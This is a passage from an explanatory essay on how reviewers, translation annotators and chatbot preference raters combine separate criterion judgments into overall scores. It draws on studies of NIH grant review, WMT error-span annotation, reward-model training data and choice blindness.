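| Environment | 0.44 | −0.2 |

The approach score alone explains about 71% of the variance in overall scores (0.84²). The five criteria together explain 75%, including an interaction between approach and significance. Applications that did well on both got better overall scores than the separate effects would predict. So reviewers combined criteria in ways that a simple sum misses, as Sadler would expect, but the researchers could express this combination as a formula. *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award* reports a similar pattern in a smaller NIH scheme for early-career researchers, where the overall score correlated at 0.78 with the research plan and 0.49 with the environment.

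The remaining quarter of the variance isn't necessarily insight that the reviewers left unrecorded. Normally, only the reviewers assigned to an application score the criteria, whereas the whole panel votes on the overall score after a discussion that may have changed people's minds. Eblen and colleagues also had only average criterion scores, not linked to individual reviewers. As in the earlier example of two graders with different weights, averaging can leave variance unexplained even if each reviewer's overall score follows exactly from their own criterion scores. Averaging also rules out the test of comparing two reviewers' remainders.

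The criterion scores also predicted funding well, giving the correct result for 89% of applications. However, panels' scores help decide who gets funded, so this isn't an independent check. That would require comparing the scores with what the research later achieved, which would be difficult for applications NIH turned down.

The records can also help show where unequal treatment might enter. Applications from Black researchers had an average overall score of 38.1, against 34.8 for white researchers (lower is better). Among applications with the same criterion scores and other recorded characteristics, the gap was 0.6 points. *NIH peer review* (2020), which uses the preliminary scores that reviewers enter before the panel meets, concludes that the criterion scores fully account for the gap. If so, the overall judgment adds little or no racial disparity of its own. Any bias in the criterion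 scores would still carry over to the overall score, whether reviewers chose it or a formula calculated it.

NIH has since changed the form. For applications due on or after 25 January 2025, reviewers give one score for the importance of the research, which covers significance and innovation, and another for its rigour and feasibility. They no longer score the investigators or the environment, and instead judge whether expertise and resources are sufficient. One aim was to reduce the influence of reputation. Reviewers still give an overall impact score that takes everything into account. That score may now add more information to the criterion scores than it used to, because the form records less about the applicants.

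### Commensuration bias and a common formula

In *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review* (2015), the philosopher Carole Lee drew attention to how reviewers combine their judgments on separate criteria into a verdict. Commensuration means putting different qualities on a single scale, as a reviewer does when turning novelty, soundness and importance into one recommendation. It becomes biased when the reviewer weights those qualities differently from how the journal or funder intended.

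Detecting this bias requires knowing the intended weights. The Nottingham lecturers had written theirs down, so the mismatch was easy to see. NIH set no numerical weights, so the large coefficient for approach isn't by itself evidence of bias. Reviewers may have been right to think that a badly designed study of an important question is worth little.

Conference review forms leave reviewers the same freedom. A form shown in slides from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asks for scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, and then for a separate overall rating. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2021), propose learning one common mapping from all the reviews at a conference. If reviewer i gives paper j the criterion scores xᵢⱼ and the overall rating yᵢⱼ, they look for the function f that minimises the total disagreement:

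sum over all reviews of |yᵢⱼ − f(xᵢⱼ)|

The function must never give a lower rating for better criterion scores. The conference then uses f(xᵢⱼ) in place of each reviewer's own rating.

Suppose five reviews of different papers contain identical criterion scores, with overall ratings of 2, 6, 6, 7 and 7. Fitted to these reviews alone, the function assigns them all the median, 6, because it minimises the sum of absolute differences. Minimising squared differences would give the mean, 5.6. There is no true rating to fit, so Noothigattu and colleagues asked which measure of disagreement has certain desirable properties, such as preventing reviewers from pulling the result towards their own view by exaggerating. In the example, the reviewer who gave a 2 could lower the mean by giving a 1, but the median would stay at 6. Within the family of measures they considered, only the sum of absolute differences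 had all the properties they wanted.

The mapping replaces the reviewer's overall score with one computed from the criterion scores, so the new rating adds no information to them. This removes the effect of the reviewer's own weights, as intended, and of any carelessness in the final rating. But it also discards any reasons that the reviewer didn't record in the criterion scores. The reviewer may have given the 2 because of an unusual dislike of small advances. Or they may have known that another group had published the same result a year earlier, and given a low but not unusual score for contribution. The mapping raises the rating to 6 in both cases.

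It also doesn't remove the halo effect. If a reviewer dislikes a paper and marks it down on every criterion, f will give the paper a low rating too. So the proposal works best when reviewers judge the criteria carefully and differ mainly in their priorities. A conference that is unsure whether its reviewers do this could calculate f but keep the original ratings, and ask reviewers to explain any large gap between the two.

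### AI reviews without scores

At the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), all 22,977 papers that entered full review received a clearly labelled AI review in addition to human reviews. The AI reviews listed strengths and weaknesses but contained no scores or recommendations.

AAAI (2025) presented the omission of ratings from its AI reviews as one of several ways to keep human judgment first. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) states that the AI review is meant to be factual and that subjective judgments remain with human reviewers. In its instructions to reviewers, AAAI more tentatively called the omission "an experiment for the pilot program".

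*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human reviews for finding technical errors and 0.61 points higher for raising points that people hadn't considered. But respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues. The most frequent complaint about the pilot in written comments was that the AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty and significance. People chose whether to respond, so these opinions may not be typical.

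Those complaints show that a review without a score still contains judgments. A reviewer who lists 15 weaknesses has already decided what counts as a weakness, and readers need to know which are serious. The AI system also lost some findings when it put its reviews together. When Biswas and colleagues tested it by planting errors in published papers, the stage that examined significance caught 53% of the planted errors concerning significance, but the finished reviews mentioned only 45%.

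An overall score might have helped readers see how serious the listed weaknesses were. But a system that judges significance poorly might have produced a misleading score, and human reviewers might have given it too much weight. The pilot can't settle this because it had no AI scores. NeurIPS designed an experiment for 2026 that randomly assigns reviewers to work alone or with a language model they can consult. A conference could also have an AI reviewer record a score that nobody sees until decisions are final, then check whether the score and the written review together predict a paper's later influence better than the review alone.

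## Translation quality: marked errors and the score given after them

In machine translation research, annotators often mark the errors in a translation and then give it an overall score. Researchers can calculate a second score from the marked errors and check which score agrees better with an independent annotator's work. Most of the evidence comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which ranks translation systems every year with the help of human annotators.

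### Three ways to score a translation

In *Direct Assessment*, annotators compare a translation with the source text and give only a score from 0 to 100. WMT made this its official method in 2017 because it is fast and doesn't need specialists. The scores vary a lot, though, so a reliable ranking needs many of them.

*Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM) asks for errors only. Trained annotators highlight each error, assign it to a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and label it major or minor. A formula then gives the score:

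score = −5 × (number of major errors) − 1 × (number of minor errors)

Under MQM, a translation with one major and two minor errors gets −7. *REBEAL* (2026) sets out WMT's full version, which also deducts 25 points for text that isn't a translation at all and only 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. MQM can cost up to ten times as much per segment (a sentence or paragraph) as Direct Assessment.

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) introduced *Error Span Annotation* (ESA) as a cheaper alternative to MQM. Annotators highlight errors and label them major or minor, but don't categorise them by type. They then judge the segment's overall quality on a scale from 0 to 100, where 33 means "some meaning preserved" and 66 means most meaning preserved. Researchers can use this score or calculate one from the marked errors with the MQM formula.

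### The founding experiment

Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on 13 German translations of the same English texts, 12 by machines and one by a human. Two groups of annotators used ESA, and a third group, with MQM experience, used MQM. The researchers compared all the results with expert MQM annotations that WMT had collected independently in 2023. The comparison covered 2,027 translated segments.

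They measured agreement by Kendall correlation, which compares segments two at a time. The correlation is high when two sets of scores usually rank the same segment in each pair higher, and zero when they agree on the order as often as they disagree.

| Score | Correlation with the expert set |
|---|---|
| First ESA group, judged score | 0.227 |
| First ESA group, score computed from its marks | 0.170 |
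| Second ESA group, judged score | 0.250 |
| Second ESA group, score computed from its marks | 0.236 |
| New MQM group, computed score | 0.189 |
| WMT's own Direct Assessment, judged score | 0.209 |

In both ESA groups, the judged score agreed better with the experts than the score computed from the same people's error marks. With about 2,000 segments, the sampling error in these correlations is roughly 0.015, so the judged score's advantage of 0.014 in the second group could be chance, but its advantage of 0.057 in the first group probably isn't. All the correlations are low, including the one between two sets of MQM annotations.

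The expert set is an awkward standard for comparison because its scores are also computed from marked errors. This should favour the computed scores, which makes the first group's result more impressive. But the expert scores don't reflect anything that MQM doesn't count as an error, such as a dull style. The judged score's advantage must therefore come from predicting errors that the experts marked.

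### Errors that annotators notice but don't mark

The simplest explanation is that annotators register some errors without marking them. The ESA annotators left many errors unmarked. The first ESA group marked 0.45 errors per segment and the second group 1.00, while the experts marked 3.37. The experts' marks overlapped with 93% of the ESA marks, but the ESA marks overlapped with only 29% of the experts'.

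Even experienced annotators leave some errors unmarked. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional MQM annotators to review their own finished work. The annotators deleted about a tenth of their marks but added 30% more in Chinese–English translations and 41% more in English–German ones.

To test whether unmarked errors affect the score, Kocmi and colleagues planted errors by replacing part of a translation with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". Each annotator rated both the original and the damaged version. ESA annotators gave the damaged version a lower score in 86% of cases, but marked more errors in it in only 54%, and marked the planted error itself in 56%.

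So in at least 30% of cases, the score fell even though the annotator hadn't marked the planted error. Some of these drops must be noise, since people rarely score the same sentence identically twice. But if scores had moved at random in the 44% of cases where the annotator left the error unmarked, they would have fallen in about half of them, or 22% of all cases. The actual share was higher, so the annotators had evidently noticed some of the errors they left unmarked.

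The annotators had learned from the tutorial that they could do this. The instructions for one practice item, about how natural a translation sounded, were to mark no words but set the score at around 70.

However, comparing 86% with 54% exaggerates the score's advantage. An annotator who marks one minor error in the original and one major error in the damaged version has recorded the damage without marking more errors, and a computed score would have fallen. For the MQM group, whose job was to mark every error, the computed score fell in 78% of cases. Random words are also much easier to notice than an ordinary mistranslation, so the test provides little evidence about subtle errors.

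### Weighing errors in context

Annotators may also judge more accurately than the formula how much each marked error matters. One source text in the experiment reads "I've entered the burrata dimension". The German translation uses a verb for entering data into a computer. That verb takes a different auxiliary from the correct verb, so the annotator marked two words. The formula counts two errors, but the annotator could see that there was only one, and gave the translation 70.

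Changing the weight of major errors relative to minor ones wouldn't help. Kocmi and colleagues looked for the weights that best reproduced the annotators' own scores and found that a major error should count 4.8 times as much as a minor one, almost exactly the ratio in the formula. If context matters, it must be because two errors with the same label can do different amounts of damage, as with the two accuracy scores of 3 in the warfarin example.

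Translations into Egyptian Arabic at WMT in 2025 are an extreme case. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, estimate that 60% of them were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Annotators were told to give such a translation a single mark and a score of 0. If that mark was major, the simple formula would deduct five points, the same as for one serious mistake in an otherwise perfect paragraph. The judged score adds information here partly because ESA has no error categories, whereas an MQM annotator could have recorded that the text was in the wrong language.

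### Ties and length

The formula also gives many segments the same score. Since the first ESA group averaged 0.45 marks per segment, at least 55% of its segments had no marks and a computed score of 0. At least 30% of all pairs of segments were therefore tied. The judged scores had far more possible values, so they could separate many of these pairs.

Having fewer ties does not by itself raise the version of the Kendall correlation that Kocmi and colleagues used. That version counts a tied pair as neither agreement nor disagreement, so breaking ties at random would add about as many disagreements as agreements and leave the correlation roughly unchanged. Breaking ties improves the correlation only if the judged score is higher, more often than not, for the segment that the experts thought better, which requires information that the computed score lacks.

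That information could simply be the length of the text. The formula adds up errors, so repeating a text doubles the deduction. This can't be why the computed score did worse, because the expert set has the same property. However, annotators gave slightly lower scores to longer segments, which also have more room for errors for the experts to mark. An annotator who marked nothing in two segments but scored the longer one lower would therefore often agree with the experts, but anyone could make the same prediction by counting words.

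### How to separate the explanations

Kocmi and colleagues published their annotations, so other researchers could test these explanations. They could first predict the expert score from the length of the text and everything in an annotator's marks, including their number, severity and extent, then check whether adding the judged score improves the prediction on new segments.

Segments where an annotator marked no errors would isolate the effect of unmarked errors, because there are no marks to affect the score. If, after controlling for length, the annotator gave lower scores to those segments in which experts found errors, the scores must reflect errors that the annotator didn't mark.

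Testing for context is harder. Researchers could look at segments where the annotator and the experts marked the same errors, which leaves little unmarked. But the expert score can't serve as the target, because it gives nearly the same weight to every error with the same label. They would need a measure not based on counting errors, such as how well readers who see only the translation answer questions about the text.

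They could also apply the two-rater test described for exam marking, which checks whether two annotators' judged scores are correlated after removing what each annotator's own marks predict. As before, a correlation could come from a shared bias, such as a dislike of a certain style.

### The 2025 and 2026 campaigns

WMT now has suitable data for this on a much larger scale. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign in which professional translators used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for two. For the ESA pairs, every segment has two annotations, and the official rankings use the judged scores. The organisers dropped planted errors, which they considered expensive and unreliable, and instead gave all the annotators for a language the same task. Correlations between their scores on it ranged from 0.17 for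 Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, where many translations got a 0. Languages with more marked errors didn't have better agreement.

Annotators agreed less about where the errors were. Almaghout and colleagues compared pairs of annotators on a scale from 0 (no marks in common) to 1 (every mark overlaps). The average was 0.45 for all marks and 0.23 for minor ones. They suggest that calculating a score from such marks may increase its variance, but they didn't compare the same annotators' judged and calculated scores.

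*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.69 between the number of errors people marked and the judged score in data from the 2025 campaign. The number of marks alone therefore accounts for about 48% of the variance in the score. The severity of the errors must explain some of the rest. Context, unmarked errors, differences in strictness between annotators, or noise could explain the remainder.

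For 2026, WMT (2026) switched to a version of ESA that shows annotators three translations of the same text at once and still has them mark errors before scoring. The campaign used Pearmut, an annotation tool that Zouhar and Kocmi (2026, *Pearmut*) designed for such comparisons. Kanojia and colleagues count 561,481 marked errors in the released data, from 383 annotators who reviewed the output of 48 systems.

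Kanojia and colleagues also report figures that allow a rough comparison of marks and scores. Translations that people wrote from scratch had 1.22 marks per segment, 0.30 of them major. Machine translations that people had corrected had 0.81, 0.36 of them major. The MQM formula would put the corrected translations slightly ahead, at −2.25 against −2.42, but annotators scored the translations written from scratch above those of every other system. The two kinds of translation didn't cover exactly the same segments, so the difference in texts may explain this. It is also what we would expect if annotators were giving credit for qualities they can't highlight.

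Marking errors first could reduce the information that an overall score adds to the marks, much as giving reasons can change people's later choices between chatbot answers. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues offer two possible reasons why literary texts got the highest scores of any type in 2025. The organisers hadn't selected these texts for difficulty, and annotators who have just been looking for errors may give high scores to translations that have no errors but lose the author's voice. If the second reason is right, marking errors first makes the score annotators give follow the marks more closely.

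### AI-suggested error marks

Finding errors takes up much of an annotator's time, so in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had a system based on GPT-4 mark likely errors first. Professional translators could then delete, change or add marks before giving their own score. The study used the same English–German texts as the founding experiment.

| | ESA | ESA with AI suggestions |
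|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average judged score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Agreement between annotators, judged score | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Agreement between annotators, computed score | 0.327 | 0.671 |
| Judged score fell after a planted error | 86% | 76% |
| Annotator marked the planted error | 56% | 71% |

The number of marks more than tripled, but most of the increase came from the AI, which suggested 1.51 errors per segment. The average judged score fell by about five points. Zouhar and colleagues think the suggestions may have drawn attention to the translations' faults. But more marks don't always mean lower scores. In the founding experiment, the second ESA group marked twice as many errors as the first but gave a higher average score, 84.5.

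Agreement between annotators improved for both scores, and became higher for the computed score than for the judged one. Much of the computed score's improvement is automatic, because two annotators who start from the same suggestions and change few of them will end up with similar marks. The judged scores aren't independent of the suggestions either, since both annotators saw the same highlighted words before scoring. Better agreement could therefore mean that the suggestions helped the annotators notice real errors or that the suggestions misled them both in the same way. The judged scores also agreed better with WMT's expert set than those from ordinary ESA did, which is some evidence that the suggestions helped.

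By design, the AI did not mark the planted errors. Annotators working with it marked these errors more often than the ordinary ESA group, but their scores fell less often. The share of cases in which the score fell was only five percentage points higher than the share in which they marked the error, compared with 30 points higher without AI. The results with AI therefore don't clearly show that the judged score reflects errors the annotator didn't mark. Different people did the two tasks, so the AI's suggestions may not be the cause of the difference.

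Zouhar and colleagues found little sign that annotators became less careful over time, since they made about as many edits at the end of the task as at the beginning. Riley and colleagues tested blind trust more directly by adding fake major errors to the marks annotators were reviewing. On average, annotators left 13% of the fakes unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German, and one annotator accepted 79%. Under the MQM formula, each accepted fake takes five points off a translation's score. An ESA annotator could in principle leave a doubtful mark in place and still give a high score, but neither experiment tested this.

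AI suggestions can also miss many errors. The annotators in Riley and colleagues' study marked roughly two new errors for every one the AI systems had suggested. Zouhar and colleagues' annotators, however, added no errors to 88% of the segments in which the AI had found none. They gave segments that stayed unmarked an average score of 95, and replacing those scores with 100 changed the order of only one pair of translation systems. The scores for unmarked segments therefore added almost nothing to the ranking of systems, although they could still help to tell individual translations apart.

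The suggestions can also favour particular systems. GPT-4 produced the suggestions, and both its own marks and the annotators' final scores ranked a GPT-4 translation system first. Zouhar and colleagues treat this as a sign of bias and propose using two different models to suggest errors. They also advise against using the resulting scores to test automatic evaluation methods, because the AI that suggested the errors is one of those methods.

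## Preference labels for chatbots: overall choices and stated reasons

Translation annotators usually score one text at a time. Most of the human data for training chatbots consists of choices between two answers, so developers need a way to turn these choices into a score for a single answer.

### From choices to rewards

The standard method is the *Bradley-Terry model*. It assumes that every answer has a value r, and that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their values:

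P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The chance is 50% if the values are equal, 73% if A leads by 1, and 88% if A leads by 2.

A reward model calculates a reward, r, from the text of the question and the answer. In training, the developer adjusts the model to minimise the sum, over all labels, of −log P(chosen answer wins). Each label raises the reward of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the change is larger if the model had given the rejected answer the higher reward. P depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself.

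The labels also reveal only the difference in *total* value. Suppose answer A is 2 points more accurate than B but 1 point less clear, and three graders each value an answer by a weighted sum:

| | Weight on accuracy | Weight on clarity | A's lead | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 73% |
| Grader 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 | 73% |
| Grader 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 73% |

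Grader 3 doesn't care about clarity, but a developer could collect a thousand labels from each grader on pairs like this one and see no difference between the graders. The graders would differ on other pairs. For example, if A were 1 point better on both criteria, they would choose it 88%, 78% and 62% of the time, respectively.

Varied comparisons can reveal a grader's weights only if the qualities vary separately. If the more accurate answer is also the longer one in every pair, a grader who wants accuracy and a grader who wants length will make the same choices. The developer then can't tell from the labels whether the reward model has learned to favour accuracy or length. Even thousands of these two-way labels, each conveying at most one bit, wouldn't settle the question, but a few words of explanation from the grader would.

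Pooling labels from many people also hides how much they disagree with each other. A 73% share for A could come from graders who all lean slightly towards A, or from a group in which 73% always choose A and the rest always choose B. The fitted values are the same in both cases.

### Ratings, choices and justifications for the same answers

To compare what ratings, preferences and written reasons contribute, researchers need all three for the same answers. An early dataset that has them is *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner of the NVIDIA dataset with the Euro 2024 example. Three to five annotators judged each pair of answers. They first rated both answers on five attributes, including helpfulness and correctness. They then said which answer was better and by how much, with no option for a tie, and wrote a justification.

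Annotators agreed only moderately in their raw preferences, with a weighted kappa of 0.49 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The researchers kept the three most similar preferences for each pair, averaged them, and dropped pairs where annotators disagreed too much or the average rounded to zero. This raised agreement to 0.88 and left 7,118 pairs.

Before the zeros were dropped, the preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings, so that difference accounted for about 81% of their variance. But among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases.

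Some of that 45.5% may be due to rounding, because average ratings of 2.7 and 3.3 both become 3. The comparison also leaves out the other four attributes, and a difference in correctness might have predicted some of the choices. The figure is therefore an upper limit on how often a choice separated two answers that the full set of ratings did not.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of record and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better:

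| Training data | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, direction and strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then direction only | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then direction and strength | 93.7 |
| Written justifications that end with the choice | 88.1 |
| The choice only, in the same set-up as the justifications | 90.0 |

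Combining ratings with preferences gave the best of these results, which suggests that each contained information the other lacked. But the gain over ratings alone was 0.7 points, and each score has a sampling error of roughly half a point. The gain also appeared only when the researchers multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, so that "much better" counted three times as much as "slightly better". When they used the strengths in a different formula, the result was 93.0, no better than ratings alone.

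The model that did poorly with justifications had to write its own comparison of the two answers before choosing, and it never saw what a human had written about the test pairs. The experiment therefore tested whether imitating people's explanations improves a model's choices, not whether an explanation adds information about the pair it describes. Wang and colleagues also warn that a larger dataset, or one with more structured explanations, could lead to a different conclusion.

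### When ratings and choices conflict

Bansal, Dang and Grover reported much more conflict between the two formats in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023). Crowd workers rated 1,000 chatbot answers from 1 to 7, and crowd workers also compared the same answers in 500 pairs. The ratings and comparisons gave different results for 59% of the pairs.

Most of the disagreement between the two formats involves ties. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a preference, while the formats favoured opposite answers in only 14%. They agreed in the remaining 41%, which is not far above the 33% expected from two unrelated sets of judgments with the same shares of ties and preferences.

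The ratings and the comparisons also seem to have come from different people, 13 for each format, so some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between workers. Even when all workers compared pairs, one worker's choice matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. In the NVIDIA data, where annotators gave ratings and preferences on the same form, the two agreed closely, but people who have just rated one answer higher may feel obliged to prefer it. Neither study shows how often one person's ratings and choices would conflict if made independently.

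People don't always agree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few comparisons this gap could be chance. If we treat each judgment as a choice between two options, a 68% match rate means that a person's first choice gives about 0.1 bits of information about their choice three days later. When a choice doesn't follow from the stated reasons, the mismatch may therefore reflect this instability rather than an insight the reasons left out.

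Ratings can also disagree because people use scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, found that annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One annotator gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and another 81%. Rankings based on pairwise choices correlated more closely with the group's consensus (0.78 to 0.92) than ratings did (0.71 to 0.87).

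The format can also affect which chatbot appears to be better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings by GPT-3.5 and another on its pairwise choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. They measured how often the picked answers beat those of a reference model. When people judged by choosing, the model trained on choices improved this win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the model trained on ratings by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate that format's benefit.

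Unstable labels do the most damage when the answers are close in quality. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed 30% of the labels in a training set. Reversing labels for the clearest pairs left the reward model's signal largely intact, but reversing them for the closest pairs left little of it. *Memory-Aware* excluded "slightly better" judgments from its tests because their consistency was low. This removes noise, but it also removes the pairs where a choice is most likely to distinguish answers with the same ratings.

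### What overall scores leave out

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked which faults people consider when giving an overall score. One group of crowd workers checked 900 texts, mostly written by AI, for ten types of error, and a separate group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used the errors to predict the overall scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request had much smaller effects.

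This doesn't prove that the raters cared little about facts. Workers agreed less about factual errors than about any other type, and one group's unreliable error marks will predict another group's scores poorly even if that second group cares about those errors. Raters may also have cared about facts but not checked them.

A second experiment supports the last explanation. Using hidden instructions, Hosking and colleagues made chatbots answer either cautiously or assertively. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers for factual errors themselves and compared the results with the crowd workers':

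| Style of answer | Factual errors found by crowd workers | Factual errors found by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, while the workers found the fewest there. Perceived assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. So the overall scores and the itemized reasons were probably wrong in the same direction, and combining them wouldn't have corrected the mistake.

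The study also found signs of a halo effect. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes paired a question with an answer to a different question. Workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more of them as factually wrong and self-contradictory, even though the mismatch affected neither problem.

### Using explanations to adjust ratings

People's explanations may show that they mean different things by the same rating. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023), crowd workers judged answers to questions about articles. They rated each answer as complete or as missing minor, major or all relevant information, and explained why. In one case, workers disagreed about whether the missing information was minor or major, although several of them pointed to the same omission.

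GPT-4 then converted each label and explanation into a score from 0 to 100, using a rubric that, for example, deducted 5 to 30 points for missing minor details. Three experts applied the same rubric to 145 of the workers' judgments. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' average by 8.1 points. A fixed conversion of the four labels to 100, 70, 30 and 0 differed by 10.1 points.

Most of this improvement came from better spacing of the four labels and didn't depend on reading each explanation. When the researchers replaced every score with GPT-4's average for that label, the error was 8.4 points. The explanations did help to distinguish between answers that lacked only minor details. Among these answers, GPT-4's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.45, while the label alone couldn't have ranked them.

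Agreement between workers hardly changed, at 0.33 before the conversion and 0.32 after it. The experts scored the workers' feedback rather than making new judgments of the answers. The study is therefore good evidence that explanations add information about what a rater meant by a label, but it doesn't show that the adjusted scores describe the answers more accurately.

### Choices beside criterion choices and highlighted text

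Newer datasets record reasons in more detail. The Chris Tucker example comes from the *PRIMEAPE* dataset, from November 2026, which contains 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with one annotator per pair. Mikhailov and colleagues told annotators to judge every criterion independently.

| | Pairs judged a tie |
|---|---|
| Relevance | 42.7% |
| Naturalness | 38.4% |
| Truthfulness | 72.4% |
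| Safety | 94.6% |
| Overall quality | 13.8% |

In 10.2% of pairs, the annotator preferred each answer on at least one criterion. A reader can't predict the overall choice in these pairs without knowing how the annotator weighs the criteria. In the other 89.8%, either all the criteria tied or those that didn't tie favored the same answer.

Mikhailov and colleagues don't report how often the overall choice departed from the criterion choices, but the ties allow a rough estimate for English. Annotators judged 52.4% of English pairs a tie on relevance, 46.5% on naturalness, 85.7% on truthfulness and 96.0% on safety. If ties on different criteria were unrelated, about 20% of pairs would tie on all four, and the share would be higher if ties tended to occur together. Annotators called only 13.8% of English pairs a tie overall, so in at least 6% of pairs they probably preferred one answer overall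 without preferring either on any criterion. This estimate would be too high if annotators who saw no difference on three criteria tried to find one on the fourth. The researchers have released the data, so anyone could count the exact share.

In the French data, by contrast, annotators judged 4.9% of pairs a tie on relevance and the same share a tie overall. Their explanations averaged 52.8 words for relevance and 52.7 for overall quality. They may have treated overall quality as the same thing as relevance, in which case the overall choice added no information.

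Even an exact count wouldn't separate insight from noise. Researchers also can't use the two-rater test described for exam marking, because each pair has only one annotator.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the passages they liked or disliked in two long answers and ticked boxes to explain each mark before choosing the better answer. Their reasons were mostly complaints, with an average of 4.7 disliked passages marked per answer and only 0.5 liked ones.

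Four annotators judged the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on their choices (kappa 0.47) but hardly at all on the exact passages and their attributes, a pattern similar to the one in translation. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that the annotators weren't asked to mark everything, so one person might well endorse another's marks. Annotators may also have marked different passages but still agreed on which answer had more faults, so the result doesn't prove that the choices contained unrecorded reasons. The researchers don't report how often people chose the answer with more disliked passages.

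The highlights were useful for training. The researchers had a language model rewrite the disliked passages one at a time, then trained it to prefer each new version to the previous one. In human comparisons, the resulting model reached an Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) of 1634, compared with 1465 for a model trained on the A/B choices. The test used only 40 questions, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. The comparison also favours highlights because each annotated answer yielded several training pairs, and the two models had different preliminary training. The researchers didn't train a model on both records, so they can't say whether the choices would add anything to the highlights.

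### Did the stated reasons cause the choice?

Psychologists have questioned since the 1970s whether people's stated reasons explain their choices, but a developer who reads "A gets the medicines right" will probably assume that this is why the grader chose A. Wu describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people instead cited differences they thought they saw.

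Ben Newell and David Shanks replied in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014) that position may not have been the immediate cause of the choice. Someone who inspects the stockings from left to right, and switches whenever the next pair seems at least as good, will often choose a pair on the right. That person would be correct in saying that they chose by comparing quality, but unaware of how the order of inspection affected the choice.

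Chatbot annotators may have similar tendencies. In the NVIDIA data from 2024, they preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. In *PRIMEAPE*, annotators chose the first answer in 58% to 64% of non-tied judgments on every criterion except safety. This may be because better models produced more of the answers in the favoured position. But if position did influence the annotators, their written reasons are unlikely to reveal it.

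Research on *choice blindness* is a stronger reason to doubt the explanations that people give afterwards. In the original experiments, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often explained a choice they hadn't made. When the swaps involved moral and political opinions, people noticed between a third and a half of them.

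Wu repeated the experiment with 50 people who were comparing chatbot answers. After each choice, participants saw the chosen answer on a new page and were asked to explain why they had chosen it. In 200 cases the page showed the rejected answer instead, and participants reported only 9% of these swaps. One person had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, the same person praised it as "specific and accurate".

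Some participants may have noticed more than they reported. Forty percent showed some awareness of the swaps, and some justifications described the answer the person had actually chosen. The page also displayed only one answer and stated that the participant had selected it, so people had to remember two unfamiliar texts and may have trusted the page over their own memory. Anyone who had found the answers almost equally good could have praised either one honestly.

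The experiment shows that a fluent justification is weak evidence that the label is right. When people didn't notice that the answers had been swapped, they wrote justifications about as long as genuine ones, in about the same time. The experiment doesn't show that people invent their reasons when nobody has swapped the answers. A collector who wants to use justifications as a check should at least keep both answers on the screen.

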